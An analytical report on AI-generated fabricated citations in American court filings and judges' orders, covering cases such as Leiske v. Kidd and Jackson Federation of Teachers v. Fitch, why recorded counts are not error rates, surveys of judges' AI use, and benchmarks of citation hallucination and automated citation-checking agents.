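Vaquill sorted its 587 entries by field of law, which Pfefferkorn did not do for her cases. Contract disputes were the most common, with 135 entries, followed by tort (76), civil rights (68) and employment (61). The field was blank in 63. These are ordinary kinds of civil litigation, so the order probably reflects what American courts hear more than which lawyers are careless. Testing that would require the number of filings in each field.

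ChatGPT is the tool named most often in both counts, at about half. However, most orders don't identify a tool. In Vaquill's download, 466 of the 587 entries describe it only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Of the 117 that name one, roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold specifically to lawyers, such as Westlaw's or LexisNexis's AI tools. In one of these, from April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Demir cites a more recent filing whose author had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Such tools may well make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT, but lawyers may also trust them more, and the two effects can't be separated using court records.

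### Leiske v. Kidd

Richard Rollo, a lawyer in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, had nearly every protection that people recommend: training, a written policy, colleagues to check the citations and the support of a large firm. He was a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger in Wilmington. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use.

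Rollo's clients had won before a magistrate in a dispute over the advancement of legal fees. The other side objected to the magistrate's report, and Rollo had to respond. He used Perplexity to help draft and condense the arguments, then asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations. The firm's policy, in force since July 2025, required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy. Rollo did not verify the authorities himself or recheck the citations after his colleagues' review, and he filed the brief on 22 January 2026.

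Five days later, the defendants' reply pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented propositions of law. On 28 January Rollo wrote to the court, acknowledged the use of the AI tool and blamed an oversight in the paralegal's cite check. The corrected brief he filed with the letter removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the statements themselves, including the one about *Perconti*.

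The defendants' lawyers set out the remaining misrepresentations in a letter dated the same day. They wrote that the new version fixed the errors "as if they are typographical only", and that the plaintiffs' summary judgment papers had similar problems. On 29 January Rollo defended the legal propositions, accused the defendants' lawyers of seeking a "litigation advantage", and complained that they should have talked to him before going to the judge. Will later rejected that complaint, because lawyers have nothing to negotiate when one of them has submitted false citations.

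On 2 February she ruled for Rollo's clients on the fee dispute but did not decide on sanctions. On 1 July she ordered Rollo and the firm to explain themselves under oath. Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reports that both apologised and asked her not to impose sanctions. Law360's *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions* reports that another firm asked permission to submit facts about what it called inconsistencies in their account.

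On 13 November 2026, Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself and did not penalise the firm. According to Law360, as quoted in Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, she found that he "showed a lack of care" by failing to verify the brief. Under Delaware's version of Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its partners' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Brinsa reports that Will found the circumstances exceptional because of the firm's policy and because more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. She did not order Rollo to take such a course, since he had already taken several and led the firm's internal training.

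Rollo clearly knew that AI makes things up. Errors got through in the first brief because the signer left the checking to others, who either missed them or made corrections that never reached the final text. In a July order, Will asked which of these had happened.

The correction is harder to explain, because by then Rollo knew that the quotations were false and had the names of the cases. Will asked whether he had personally reviewed the opinions before he filed the new version. He may have failed to check them again, even though the brief was already under close scrutiny. Otherwise, he either read *Perconti* and still thought it supported him, which would be a failure of judgment, or saw that it didn't and filed anyway. The opposing lawyers recognised the problem within a day, so a competent lawyer who knew the case could easily have caught it.

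### Other corrections and other accounts

Lawyers had corrected a brief this way before Rollo did. In December 2025 a federal court in Oregon ruled on the conduct of lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* who had deleted fake cases from their papers but left in the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. Vaquill reports that the court called this a coverup. The amounts imposed in the case totaled $110,204.38, the largest figure for any American lawyer on the list, though such totals can include the other side's legal fees. Deleting a fake citation is quick, but repairing the argument requires finding real authority for it, which may not exist.

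In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, two lawyers filed a motion to correct their errors but did not disclose that AI had caused them. The Ninth Circuit fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It wrote that it might have imposed lighter sanctions if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised in that motion.

A US Justice Department lawyer also gave the court a false explanation for his errors. Brinsa summarises a finding by the department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates the department's lawyers, about an assistant US attorney who filed a document with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. When the court ordered the government to respond, he wrote that he had filed a draft by mistake, and did not mention that the errors came from an AI platform. The office found that he had knowingly and intentionally violated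 his duty of candour in that response, and had made false and misleading statements about his AI use at a hearing. It referred him to the department's misconduct unit, so the finding was not yet a final disciplinary decision.

The excuse was believable, since lawyers do sometimes file the wrong draft. If the court had accepted it, the case would have looked like a clerical error and might never have appeared on Charlotin's list.

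An English case from 2026 shows that a lawyer may rely on AI without meaning to. A senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation of how she came to rely on it "unsatisfactory". Search engines now put a machine-written answer above the links, so a lawyer who runs a search may not think that a rule about "using AI" applies. A duty to open every cited case would have covered the prosecutor's citation.

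The prosecutor's case is unusual in Britain because, according to the Guardian, most British cases come from people without legal qualifications, often in employment tribunals. Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a separate British list, announced in October that it had reached one hundred suspected and confirmed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

### The lawyers' explanations

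Most of these lawyers told the court, in one way or another, that they had not checked the citations. In the Kansas case, the federal district court ordered every lawyer named in the signature blocks to explain why AI-generated citations were "not checked and confirmed before filing". Five people had put their names to the documents, and any of them could have stopped the filing by looking up the cases. Each may have felt safer because the others' names were there too.

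In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge fined a lawyer in Fresno, California, mainly for inadequately supervising a colleague who filed AI-fabricated citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026). Bloomberg Government says fines on this ground are rare.

The clearest account of a lawyer who checked and still missed errors comes from *Pennantia v. Rose Cay Maritime*, a case in New York. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces a ten-lawyer firm's explanation. Lead counsel had looked up the cited cases in LexisNexis and confirmed they were real and relevant. But the lawyers had not compared the quotations "against the official opinions word-for-word", and some of the quotations were false.

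That lawyer did check, but with a method designed to catch a different error. Ehrlich's near miss had the same cause. Both lawyers would probably have noticed the false quotation if they had compared it with the opinion. A pure example of checking and missing an error would be someone who made that comparison and didn't see the difference. Rollo's junior colleague or the paralegal may have done this, if the errors were still in the text after their review.

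Lawyers almost never blame a lack of knowledge, except about AI itself. Pfefferkorn found that in many of her cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results. A lawyer can fix that ignorance in an afternoon, and it is quite different from being unable to tell whether *Perconti* supports a sentence about fiduciaries. Schwartz in *Mata* had both problems.

A lawyer who had read a case carefully but misunderstood it would have good reason to say so, since that would probably be a defence under Rule 11. The lawyers who were caught did not give this explanation, which is some evidence that few of them had done the reading.

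Charlotin's list is weak evidence about lawyers in general, because a misreading of a real case seldom looks like an AI error. The judge just rejects the argument. The misreading would enter the list only if the judge suspected AI, and a judge who sees a real case with a real quotation has little reason to. Court records are therefore useful for finding lawyers who did not check AI-generated work, but they seldom reveal lawyers who have lost the ability to check it. The list might look the same even if the profession were slowly losing its judgment.

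The explanations also come from people facing punishment. The Justice Department lawyer gave a false one, and so did a Colorado lawyer in *People v. Crabill*, who found the problem before a hearing, did not tell the court and blamed a legal intern. The state's disciplinary judge suspended him in November 2023. "I was too busy to check" is much less embarrassing to tell a judge than "I read it and could not tell", and the first claim is usually impossible to disprove without search logs.

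Someone also had to notice the error in each of these cases, so nearly every entry records a successful check as well as a failed one. Often it was the opposing lawyer, who had a strong motive to look. Avianca's lawyers took two weeks in *Mata*, and the defendants' lawyers in *Leiske* took five days. Occasionally the lawyer at fault reports the error. Choe-Groves writes in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, a patent case in the Delaware federal court, that counsel himself disclosed multiple AI errors in a joint brief, and that the court then ordered him to explain why it should not impose sanctions. These cases show that at least some lawyers can still find false citations when they look, but it would take an experiment to measure what share of lawyers could.

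### Why the count is not a rate

The number of recorded cases depends on several things besides how well lawyers check. Let *F* be the number of documents lawyers file in a year, *a* the share drafted with AI, *e* the share of those that still contain an AI error when they reach the court, and *q* the chance that someone notices and a judge writes about it. Then

recorded cases = F × a × e × q

Entries for American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, nearly fifteenfold. If three times as many filings involved AI and courts became five times as likely to record an error, the number would rise fifteenfold with no change in *e*. These multipliers are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real ones. *e* also reflects both the quality of the AI and the quality of human checking, because it falls when the AI improves and rises when people check less well.

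The missing denominator is the number of filings made with AI, which is hard to get because lawyers don't normally mark their drafts and a well-checked filing shows no trace of the tool. Brinsa reports that Stanford researchers have tried to detect AI-assisted text in 127,518 civil complaints filed between 2020 and 2026 in four county courts in California and Oklahoma. They calibrated their method with documented hallucination cases. Such an estimate could help with *a*, though complaints, which open a lawsuit, often cite fewer cases than the briefs in which most of these errors appear.

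*q* has probably grown since *Mata*, because opposing lawyers now know that an unfamiliar case might not exist and that finding a fake one would embarrass the other side. Software has also made fake cases easier to find. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker called PelAIkan, and the non-profit Free Law Project offers free tools for comparing AI's work with real court records, which Hicks (2026) describes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

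More people also send decisions to Charlotin. Of the 50 entries from late May 2026, 22 credit an outside source, and one contributor supplied 12 of those 22. Several Florida decisions came from one person and several Canadian ones from another. If any of these people stopped looking, the count for their courts would probably fall, even if lawyers there filed as many fabricated citations as before.

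Some errors are discovered but don't lead to a written decision. Pfefferkorn left out one lawyer whom judges had questioned about hallucinations at an oral argument, because the court had not yet issued an opinion. Other errors go unnoticed. If neither the opposing lawyer nor the judge checks a false citation, it stays in the file, and the judge may repeat it in the ruling.

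## Errors in judges' own orders and the courts' capacity to catch them

Judges can also introduce fabrications, which can do more harm in a court order than in a lawyer's brief because the order binds the parties and may be cited in other cases. Federal judges have law clerks, often recent law graduates, who research the law, draft opinions and help with checking. Even so, in 2025 two federal judges withdrew error-filled rulings that their staff had produced with AI, and a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial judge's order that relied on fake cases.

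### Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch

In 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued in June. On 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal judge since 1985, issued a temporary restraining order blocking the law until the court could hear fuller argument.

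Much of the order was wrong about the case itself. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists the errors the Fifth Circuit later described. Wingate's order named eleven plaintiffs who had never joined the suit, including the Mississippi Library Association. It attributed four phrases to the statute that do not appear in it, such as "critical race theory". It claimed, without evidence, that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law, and it cited declarations (sworn written statements) from four people who appear nowhere in the record.

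Finding these errors takes almost no legal knowledge, because anyone can compare the names with the case file and search the statute for the phrases. The state's lawyers asked Wingate to clarify the order two days after he issued it, and the plaintiffs did not object. On 23 July he replaced the order on the docket, the court's public register of the case, with a corrected version dated 20 July.

The corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 Fourth Circuit decision. Reporters at Mississippi Today searched for the case and could not find it, according to their story on News From The States. They said the citation might just be incorrect, and a law professor they consulted hesitated to blame AI. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) also reported the problem on 30 July and printed the full citation.

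The state asked Wingate to restore the original order to the docket beside the new one. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he refused on 1 August and attributed the problems to "clerical errors".

He explained himself only after Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him in October. In his reply, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, the AI search tool that Rollo used in Delaware, to pull together public information from the docket. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, but his staff had posted an early draft that skipped this review. He removed it so that nobody, particularly people without lawyers, would cite it later. He wrote that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information,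 not errors in "core legal reasoning".

This account attributes the errors in the July 20 order to a simple failure to check, but it does not explain why *Cousins* stayed in the revised order. Wingate's letter never mentions the case. By July 23 his chambers knew that the draft was unreliable, and somebody had revised it. The reviser may have fixed only what the state complained about. ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* lists complaints about parties, allegations, declarations and statutory language, but does not mention a fake case. Rollo's correction in *Leiske* was similarly narrow. Or the reviser may have searched for *Cousins*, failed to find it and left it in anyway, as Schwartz did with *Varghese*.

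### The Fifth Circuit's decision

In August 2025 Wingate replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law for the length of a lawsuit. According to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026), the state appealed this injunction, not the order drafted with AI. The appeal judges therefore had to decide how much the many fabrications in the earlier order should count against the injunction.

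In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit's clerk told the lawyers to prepare to argue whether the case should go to another judge, News From The States reports. At the hearing, one appeals judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not affected the result, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

On 22 October 2026 the panel vacated the injunction without deciding whether the law is constitutional, and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and confirmed that *Cousins* does not exist, about fifteen months after reporters had failed to find it. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, notes that the panel imposed no sanction, whereas lawyers who file fabrications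 can face fines and referral to the bar.

Smith also faulted the district court for misreading Supreme Court precedent. He wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent," had ignored and manipulated the governing law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. A misreading could come from the software, a clerk or a judge who honestly understands the precedent differently, and appeals courts reversed trial judges for misreading cases long before AI. Judge Catharina Haynes, the third member of the panel, joined only the paragraph that vacated the injunction and reassigned the case. The decision is strong evidence that Wingate's chambers issued fabrications but reveals little about whether Wingate or his clerks could still judge a legal argument.

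### In re CorMedix

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in an unrelated case on the same day Wingate withdrew his order. Shareholders had sued the drug company CorMedix for allegedly misleading investors about its progress towards regulatory approval. On 30 June 2025 Neals refused to dismiss the suit. On 22 July Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for the company, sent him a list of errors in the opinion. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, Lichtman said the company was not asking Neals to reconsider the result.

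In a letter to Neals, Grassley (2025) listed three kinds of error in the opinion: statements attributed to the defendants that they say they never made, quotations that do not appear in the cited decisions, and misstated outcomes for some of the cited cases. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) describes the made-up citations in both judges' opinions as "obvious hallucinations". That description fits most of Wingate's errors, but it fits the misstated outcomes less well because a search for the case name would not reveal them.

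Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without getting permission or telling anyone. His chambers already banned generative AI for research and drafting, though he had announced the ban only orally, and the intern's law school banned it too. Neals called the episode "unforeseeable", although his ban suggests that he had foreseen the risk.

Like Wingate, Neals said his staff had posted an early draft by mistake before the usual review. Both letters contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed", and several other passages match almost word for word. The judges were answering similar questions from the same senator through the Administrative Office of the US Courts, so they may have had the same advice. Still, the letters are hardly independent accounts. The Justice Department lawyer described earlier also blamed a draft filed by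 mistake, but investigators found his explanation false. Nothing indicates that either judge's account is untrue, but Robinson notes that even the Fifth Circuit relied on Wingate's own explanation of how the errors arose.

Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August and again refused to dismiss the suit. The false material may never have affected the outcome, but a judge who has already announced a result may also find it hard to reconsider the question afresh. The Fifth Circuit avoided this difficulty in Mississippi by sending the case to another judge.

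### Shahid v. Esaam

In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, the fake citations apparently came from a party's lawyer. Trial judges in many American state courts ask the winning side to draft the order, then sign it if they agree. This saves time where judges have little or no staff, but it means an advocate writes what becomes the court's ruling.

Nimat Shahid asked the trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not properly notified her of the proceedings. The court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. Her husband's lawyer appeared to have written the order. When Shahid pointed out the fake cases on appeal, the lawyer responded with a brief in which eleven of the fifteen citations were bogus, including one cited to support a request that Shahid pay her husband's legal fees.

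The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order in June 2025, sent the case back to the trial court and penalised the lawyer. The trial judge could have exposed both fake cases with two searches. A judge who signs a party's draft without opening the cases is in much the same position as LoDuca in *Mata*, except that LoDuca relied on a colleague and the judge relies on a lawyer paid to argue for one side.

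### Who checks a court's order

Several people normally read a brief before it affects anyone. The opposing lawyer looks for weaknesses, a clerk may check the citations, and the judge compares the two sides' arguments. If each of the three independently caught 80% of false citations, only 8 in every 1,000 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) would get past all of them.

An error made in chambers appears after the lawyers have finished arguing. If the staff skip their review and the judge relies on the staff, nobody checks the order until the parties receive it. Even if the losing side caught a hypothetical 80% of these errors, 200 of every 1,000 errors would remain. The three cases show how easily the earlier checks can be skipped.

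| Possible checker | *Jackson Federation* | *CorMedix* | *Shahid* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court staff | A clerk drafted with Perplexity, and others skipped the review | An intern researched with ChatGPT, and others skipped the review | No public account of any check |
| Trial judge | Issued the order | Issued the opinion | Signed the order |
| Losing side | Reported errors after 2 days | Reported errors after 22 days | Reported the fake cases on appeal |
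| Outsiders | Reporters could not find *Cousins* | No known part | No known part |
| Appeal court | Vacated a later injunction and reassigned the case | Did not review the withdrawn opinion | Vacated the order |

The losing side found the errors in all three cases, and the winner has little reason to complain about a favourable order. But the losers in the two federal cases were a state government and a company represented by a large law firm. A tenant or a prisoner without a lawyer would have had much more trouble finding a misquoted decision, and might not have dared to tell a judge about it. Courts are probably least likely to discover errors in orders against such people.

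Appeal courts catch only some errors, and slowly. Many losing parties never appeal, and in federal court a party usually can't appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as Neals did. Appeal judges also can't recognise careful use of AI from the text of a ruling. In February 2026 a different Fifth Circuit panel remarked on a trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he used AI on parts of a Texas election case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it was "uncertain" whether he meant the case under appeal, even though it had his ruling to review.

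### How many judges use AI

Researchers surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. Among those who replied, 61.6% had used AI in their judicial work and 22.4% used it weekly or daily, so nearly two thirds of the users used it less than once a week. Of the respondents, 45.5% had not been offered training.

With 112 replies, the 95% margin of error on the 61.6% is about nine percentage points, so if the judges who replied were typical, the true share of users is probably between 53% and 71%. But that range accounts only for random sampling error, and 390 of the judges in the sample did not answer. The share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of them had used AI, to 91%, if all of them had.

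Judges who are interested in AI seem more likely to answer questions about it, which would make 61.6% too high an estimate of how many judges use it. If the judges who did not reply were half as likely to use AI as those who did, the figure for the whole sample would be 38%. But some judges who use AI may prefer not to say so, which would make the estimate too low. The survey is good evidence that AI use is no longer rare among federal judges, but it can't establish that most of them use it.

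Judges also can't report AI use in their chambers that they don't know about. If someone had asked Neals in June 2025 whether his chambers used ChatGPT, he would presumably have said no. And a judge who uses AI every day may check its output more carefully than one who tried it once. The figures for use are therefore a poor measure of how many errors reach the docket.

In an interview study, some judges said they avoid AI for legal research because checking the results cancels out the time saved. This is Yuvaraj's verification-value paradox. These judges keep practising research, so they have less reason to fear deskilling. But if thorough checkers gain little from AI and careless ones gain a lot, the judges and clerks who use it most may tend to be the ones who check least. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it would apply less to tasks such as summarising a long record, where a rough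 answer might be useful.

### Rules for chambers

The federal judiciary had no permanent AI policy when Wingate and Neals issued their rulings. On 31 July 2025, eight days after both judges withdrew them, the Administrative Office sent courts interim guidance from a new task force. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* quotes the office describing the guidance as "general, non-technical suggestions" that leave room for experiments. The guidance warns against handing decisions to AI and advises users to verify its output and consider whether to disclose its use. Because these are only suggestions, each judge still decides how chambers use AI.

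Wingate and Neals made different choices. Neals put his ban in writing and strengthened his review of drafts. A written ban is clearer than a spoken one, but the intern had already ignored two bans. Staff who break a ban have a reason to hide it, and a reviewer who doesn't know that ChatGPT supplied the research has no special reason to check every quotation. Neals also distinguishes generative AI from ordinary research tools, which he says now unavoidably include AI. Both judges say that even their cite-checking software contains AI and that their clerks verify its results.

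Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it, and his staff attach a Westlaw printout of every case cited. Attaching printouts takes little effort and is a fairly good check for invented cases, because Westlaw has no copy of a nonexistent case such as *Cousins* to print. The printouts also show that somebody retrieved each source, though not that anyone read it. They would not have exposed the false plaintiffs, declarations and statutory phrases, which someone has to check against the case file and the statute. That check depends on the second clerk, and on nobody posting a draft before the second clerk has seen it. In July 2025, his staff bypassed the review process his chambers already had.

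California went further than the federal guidance by making its courts adopt policies. Under a rule that took effect in September 2025, every state court that allows generative AI had to have a policy on it by mid-December. The policy must prohibit entering confidential information into public AI systems and require users to take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct any hallucinations. Courts must disclose AI use to the public only when a published work consists entirely of AI output. If a clerk edited a few paragraphs of an AI draft, the court would therefore not have to disclose that it used AI.

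The California rule binds court staff in all their work, but it binds judges only in tasks other than deciding cases. A separate standard recommends similar precautions when judges decide cases but doesn't require them. A research attorney who drafted an order with Perplexity would have to verify it under the court's policy. A judge who drafted the same order alone would be subject only to the recommendation and the general duties of judicial ethics, and a clerk might not read the order before the parties did.

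## Error rates in machine-written legal text and tests of automatic citation checkers

Researchers can measure how often AI gets a citation wrong, which court records can't show, by having a model write legal documents and looking up every case it cites. They can also plant errors in real briefs and count how many an automatic checker finds, which gives some idea of how much checking people still have to do themselves.

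### Invented cases in eight versions of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had at some point been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. To create the tasks, they took real filings that contained AI errors and wrote prompts that might have produced them. One task was to draft an objection to a magistrate's recommendation that a woman should pay her court fees, using details of her joint bank account and her home. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions.

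A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, hallucinated only 1.23%, but GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57%, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.001). These figures leave out altered quotations and real cases cited for points they do not support, so the full error rate must be higher.

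The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less familiar ones. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited were landmarks with more than 500 later citations, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. An obscure case may suit the argument better, but a lawyer is less likely to know it and a free database is less likely to include it.

A small error rate per citation becomes a large one per brief. If each of *n* citations is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a brief contains at least one false citation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a brief with thirty citations:

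| Model | Share of citations that are false | Expected number in the brief | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 7.5 | over 99.9% |
| Best GPT-4o | 1.23% | 0.4 | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 2.0 | 87% |

The errors are probably not independent, since a model may invent several cases in a brief on a topic it handles poorly and none in a brief on another topic. GPT-5.1 would still average two false citations per brief, but fewer briefs would contain any, and those that did would contain more. Spot checks are a weak defence either way, because a lawyer who looks up ten of the thirty citations at random will miss both of two false ones 44% of the time.

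### Newer models with a search tool

Liu and colleagues do not describe giving these models a search tool, and GPT-5.1 is now about a year old. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions. The 13 commercial models cited almost no nonexistent sections when they could search the Thai statute book. Some small models rarely or never used the search tool, and between 2% and 24% of the sections they cited did not exist.

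The leading models still made other mistakes. They cited between 69% and 88% of the sections the court had relied on, and looking up their citations would not reveal the sections they had missed.

An answer can also cite a real section but rely on the wrong version of it. About half of the 156,650 Thai decisions that Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined cite law that has since changed. In one, the Supreme Court refused a woman's claim for a social security payment after her sister's death because the statute did not then cover siblings. A later amendment added them, and a model that used the current text allowed the claim. The section number is the same in both versions, so a check of the number alone would miss the error.

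The near-zero rate of invention may not carry over to American case law. A statute book is a complete list, and the Thai models could search all of it, but no free collection holds every American decision. Liu and colleagues' series ends with GPT-5.1.

The best-known figures for commercial legal research tools are older still. Demir cites them from a 2025 paper by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, who tested products from 2024. The tools answered from a database of real documents, and some vendors had marketed theirs as free of hallucinations, but they still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The products have since changed. The percentages also count queries rather than citations, so we can't compare them directly with the 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

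### An agent that checks citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether software could find such errors. They took 1,000 passages from federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, early enough that AI was unlikely to have written them, and planted errors in half. They made up references, swapped case names, changed page numbers and replaced a word or two in quotations with synonyms. To misrepresent cases, they had a language model alter the brief's statement of what a court had held.

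They then added 300 statements of holdings that language models had written for an earlier study, and checked each against Westlaw. Only 42 were correct. The finished set has 1,300 excerpts and 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain an error.

The checker is an agent, meaning a program in which a language model chooses each action. It keeps a list of the citations, quotations and holdings in an excerpt and marks each one as correct, false or pending. At each step, the model picks one of eight actions, such as looking up a reference in CourtListener, searching the web, or searching an opinion it has already fetched, and then updates the list. The checker stops after at most thirty steps.

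One excerpt cited *Walters v. Benedict College* by its Westlaw number, which CourtListener had no record of. A program that only looked up references would have reported the citation as fake, but the agent left it as pending and searched the web. It found a federal court document that cited the same case by the same number, and eventually marked the citation correct.

The researchers ran several models on 390 excerpts they had held back for testing. GPT-5 found the most errors when running in their agent. They also tested Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent.

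| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent cases found | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched names found | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pages found | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotations found | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented cases found | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors found (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Warnings that were correct (precision) | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% |

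(The paper gives an implausible margin of 14 points either way for the 3.6%, but a figure that low does fit Claude Code's overall recall.)

The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), so precision can be calculated from recall and F1. For GPT-5 it is 0.550 × 0.844 / (2 × 0.844 − 0.550), or 40.8%, which matches the paper's own figure. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors with the agent and its tools but only 58.2% without them, so being able to look things up helped a great deal.

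The perfect score on non-existent cases is less impressive because the researchers ensured that these citations were false by using series of law reports that do not exist. A fabricated citation from an actual court filing, such as *Varghese*, names a genuine series. The mismatched names are a better test because the reference is real and the agent has to detect that it belongs to another case. GPT-5 also detected all of the mismatches.

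### What false alarms cost

The percentages imply that the 390 excerpts contained 314 errors and that GPT-5 found 265 of them. At 40.8% precision, it must have issued about 650 warnings, of which about 385 were false, or roughly one false alarm per excerpt. Half of the excerpts contain no more than two citations.

A reviewer has to check all 650 warnings, about two and a half for every real error. At ten minutes per warning, that would take 25 minutes for each real error. The ratio would probably be worse in an ordinary brief, because about a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. In a document with fewer errors, the agent would find fewer of them but raise nearly as many false alarms.

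A reviewer can check within a minute whether a case flagged as non-existent is real, but needs legal knowledge to reject a warning that a case is misrepresented. A reviewer without that knowledge may delete a good citation, or get used to dismissing warnings and dismiss a correct one.

When the researchers reviewed GPT-5's apparent false alarms, they found more than ten real errors that the lawyers who wrote the original briefs had missed, and they corrected their answer key. One brief cited *Gieg v. DDR* as "Gieg v. DRR", and another had swapped two digits in a volume number.

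About three in four of Claude Code's warnings were correct, but it missed more than a third of the errors. The choice between the two systems depends on how much worse a missed error is than an unnecessary check, and Demir knows of no measurement of that for legal research.

Demir measured how much extra human review one precaution requires. In the test that offered models a list of holdings plus "none of these", six ordinary text-generating models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the items where the right one was missing. Demir then accepted an answer from the best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, only if a second model agreed, and sent the rest to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all items to 9.4%. The share of items that a person had to review even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is about one more unnecessary review for each wrong citation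 avoided, which most lawyers would surely accept.

### Judging whether a case supports a claim

Liu and colleagues' agent had to find each opinion before judging it. Two other studies gave models the text directly, so a missing document can't explain any failure in those tests.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, had a language model write 3,396 short claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. A quarter of the claims were accurate, half contradicted the opinion, and a quarter described something not in the opinion. Seven models then sorted the claims using the full opinions. Gemini 3 Flash did best, sorting 97% correctly, though the researchers had also used it to help build the test.

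On average, the models marked 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the claims that were missing from the opinion. The rate for missing claims ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. This weakness matters because a misrepresented case, such as *Perconti* in the Delaware dispute, usually lacks what the brief attributes to it rather than contradicting it.

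Some of these failures are debatable. One opinion upheld a conviction under a numbered section of New York's traffic law without describing the offence. Models often accepted the claim that the case involved leaving the scene of an injury accident, which is what the section forbids. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the words are not in the opinion, but I suspect many lawyers would accept the claim too.

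Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from court opinions and briefs and changed the case or page cited. The models read the passage along with the cited source, or with only the cited page if the citation gave one. They caught 93% to 100% of the citations when Verma substituted an unrelated case. When the substitute was another case cited in the same court opinion, and therefore on a related subject, they caught 74% to 93%. When Verma kept the case and changed only the page, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

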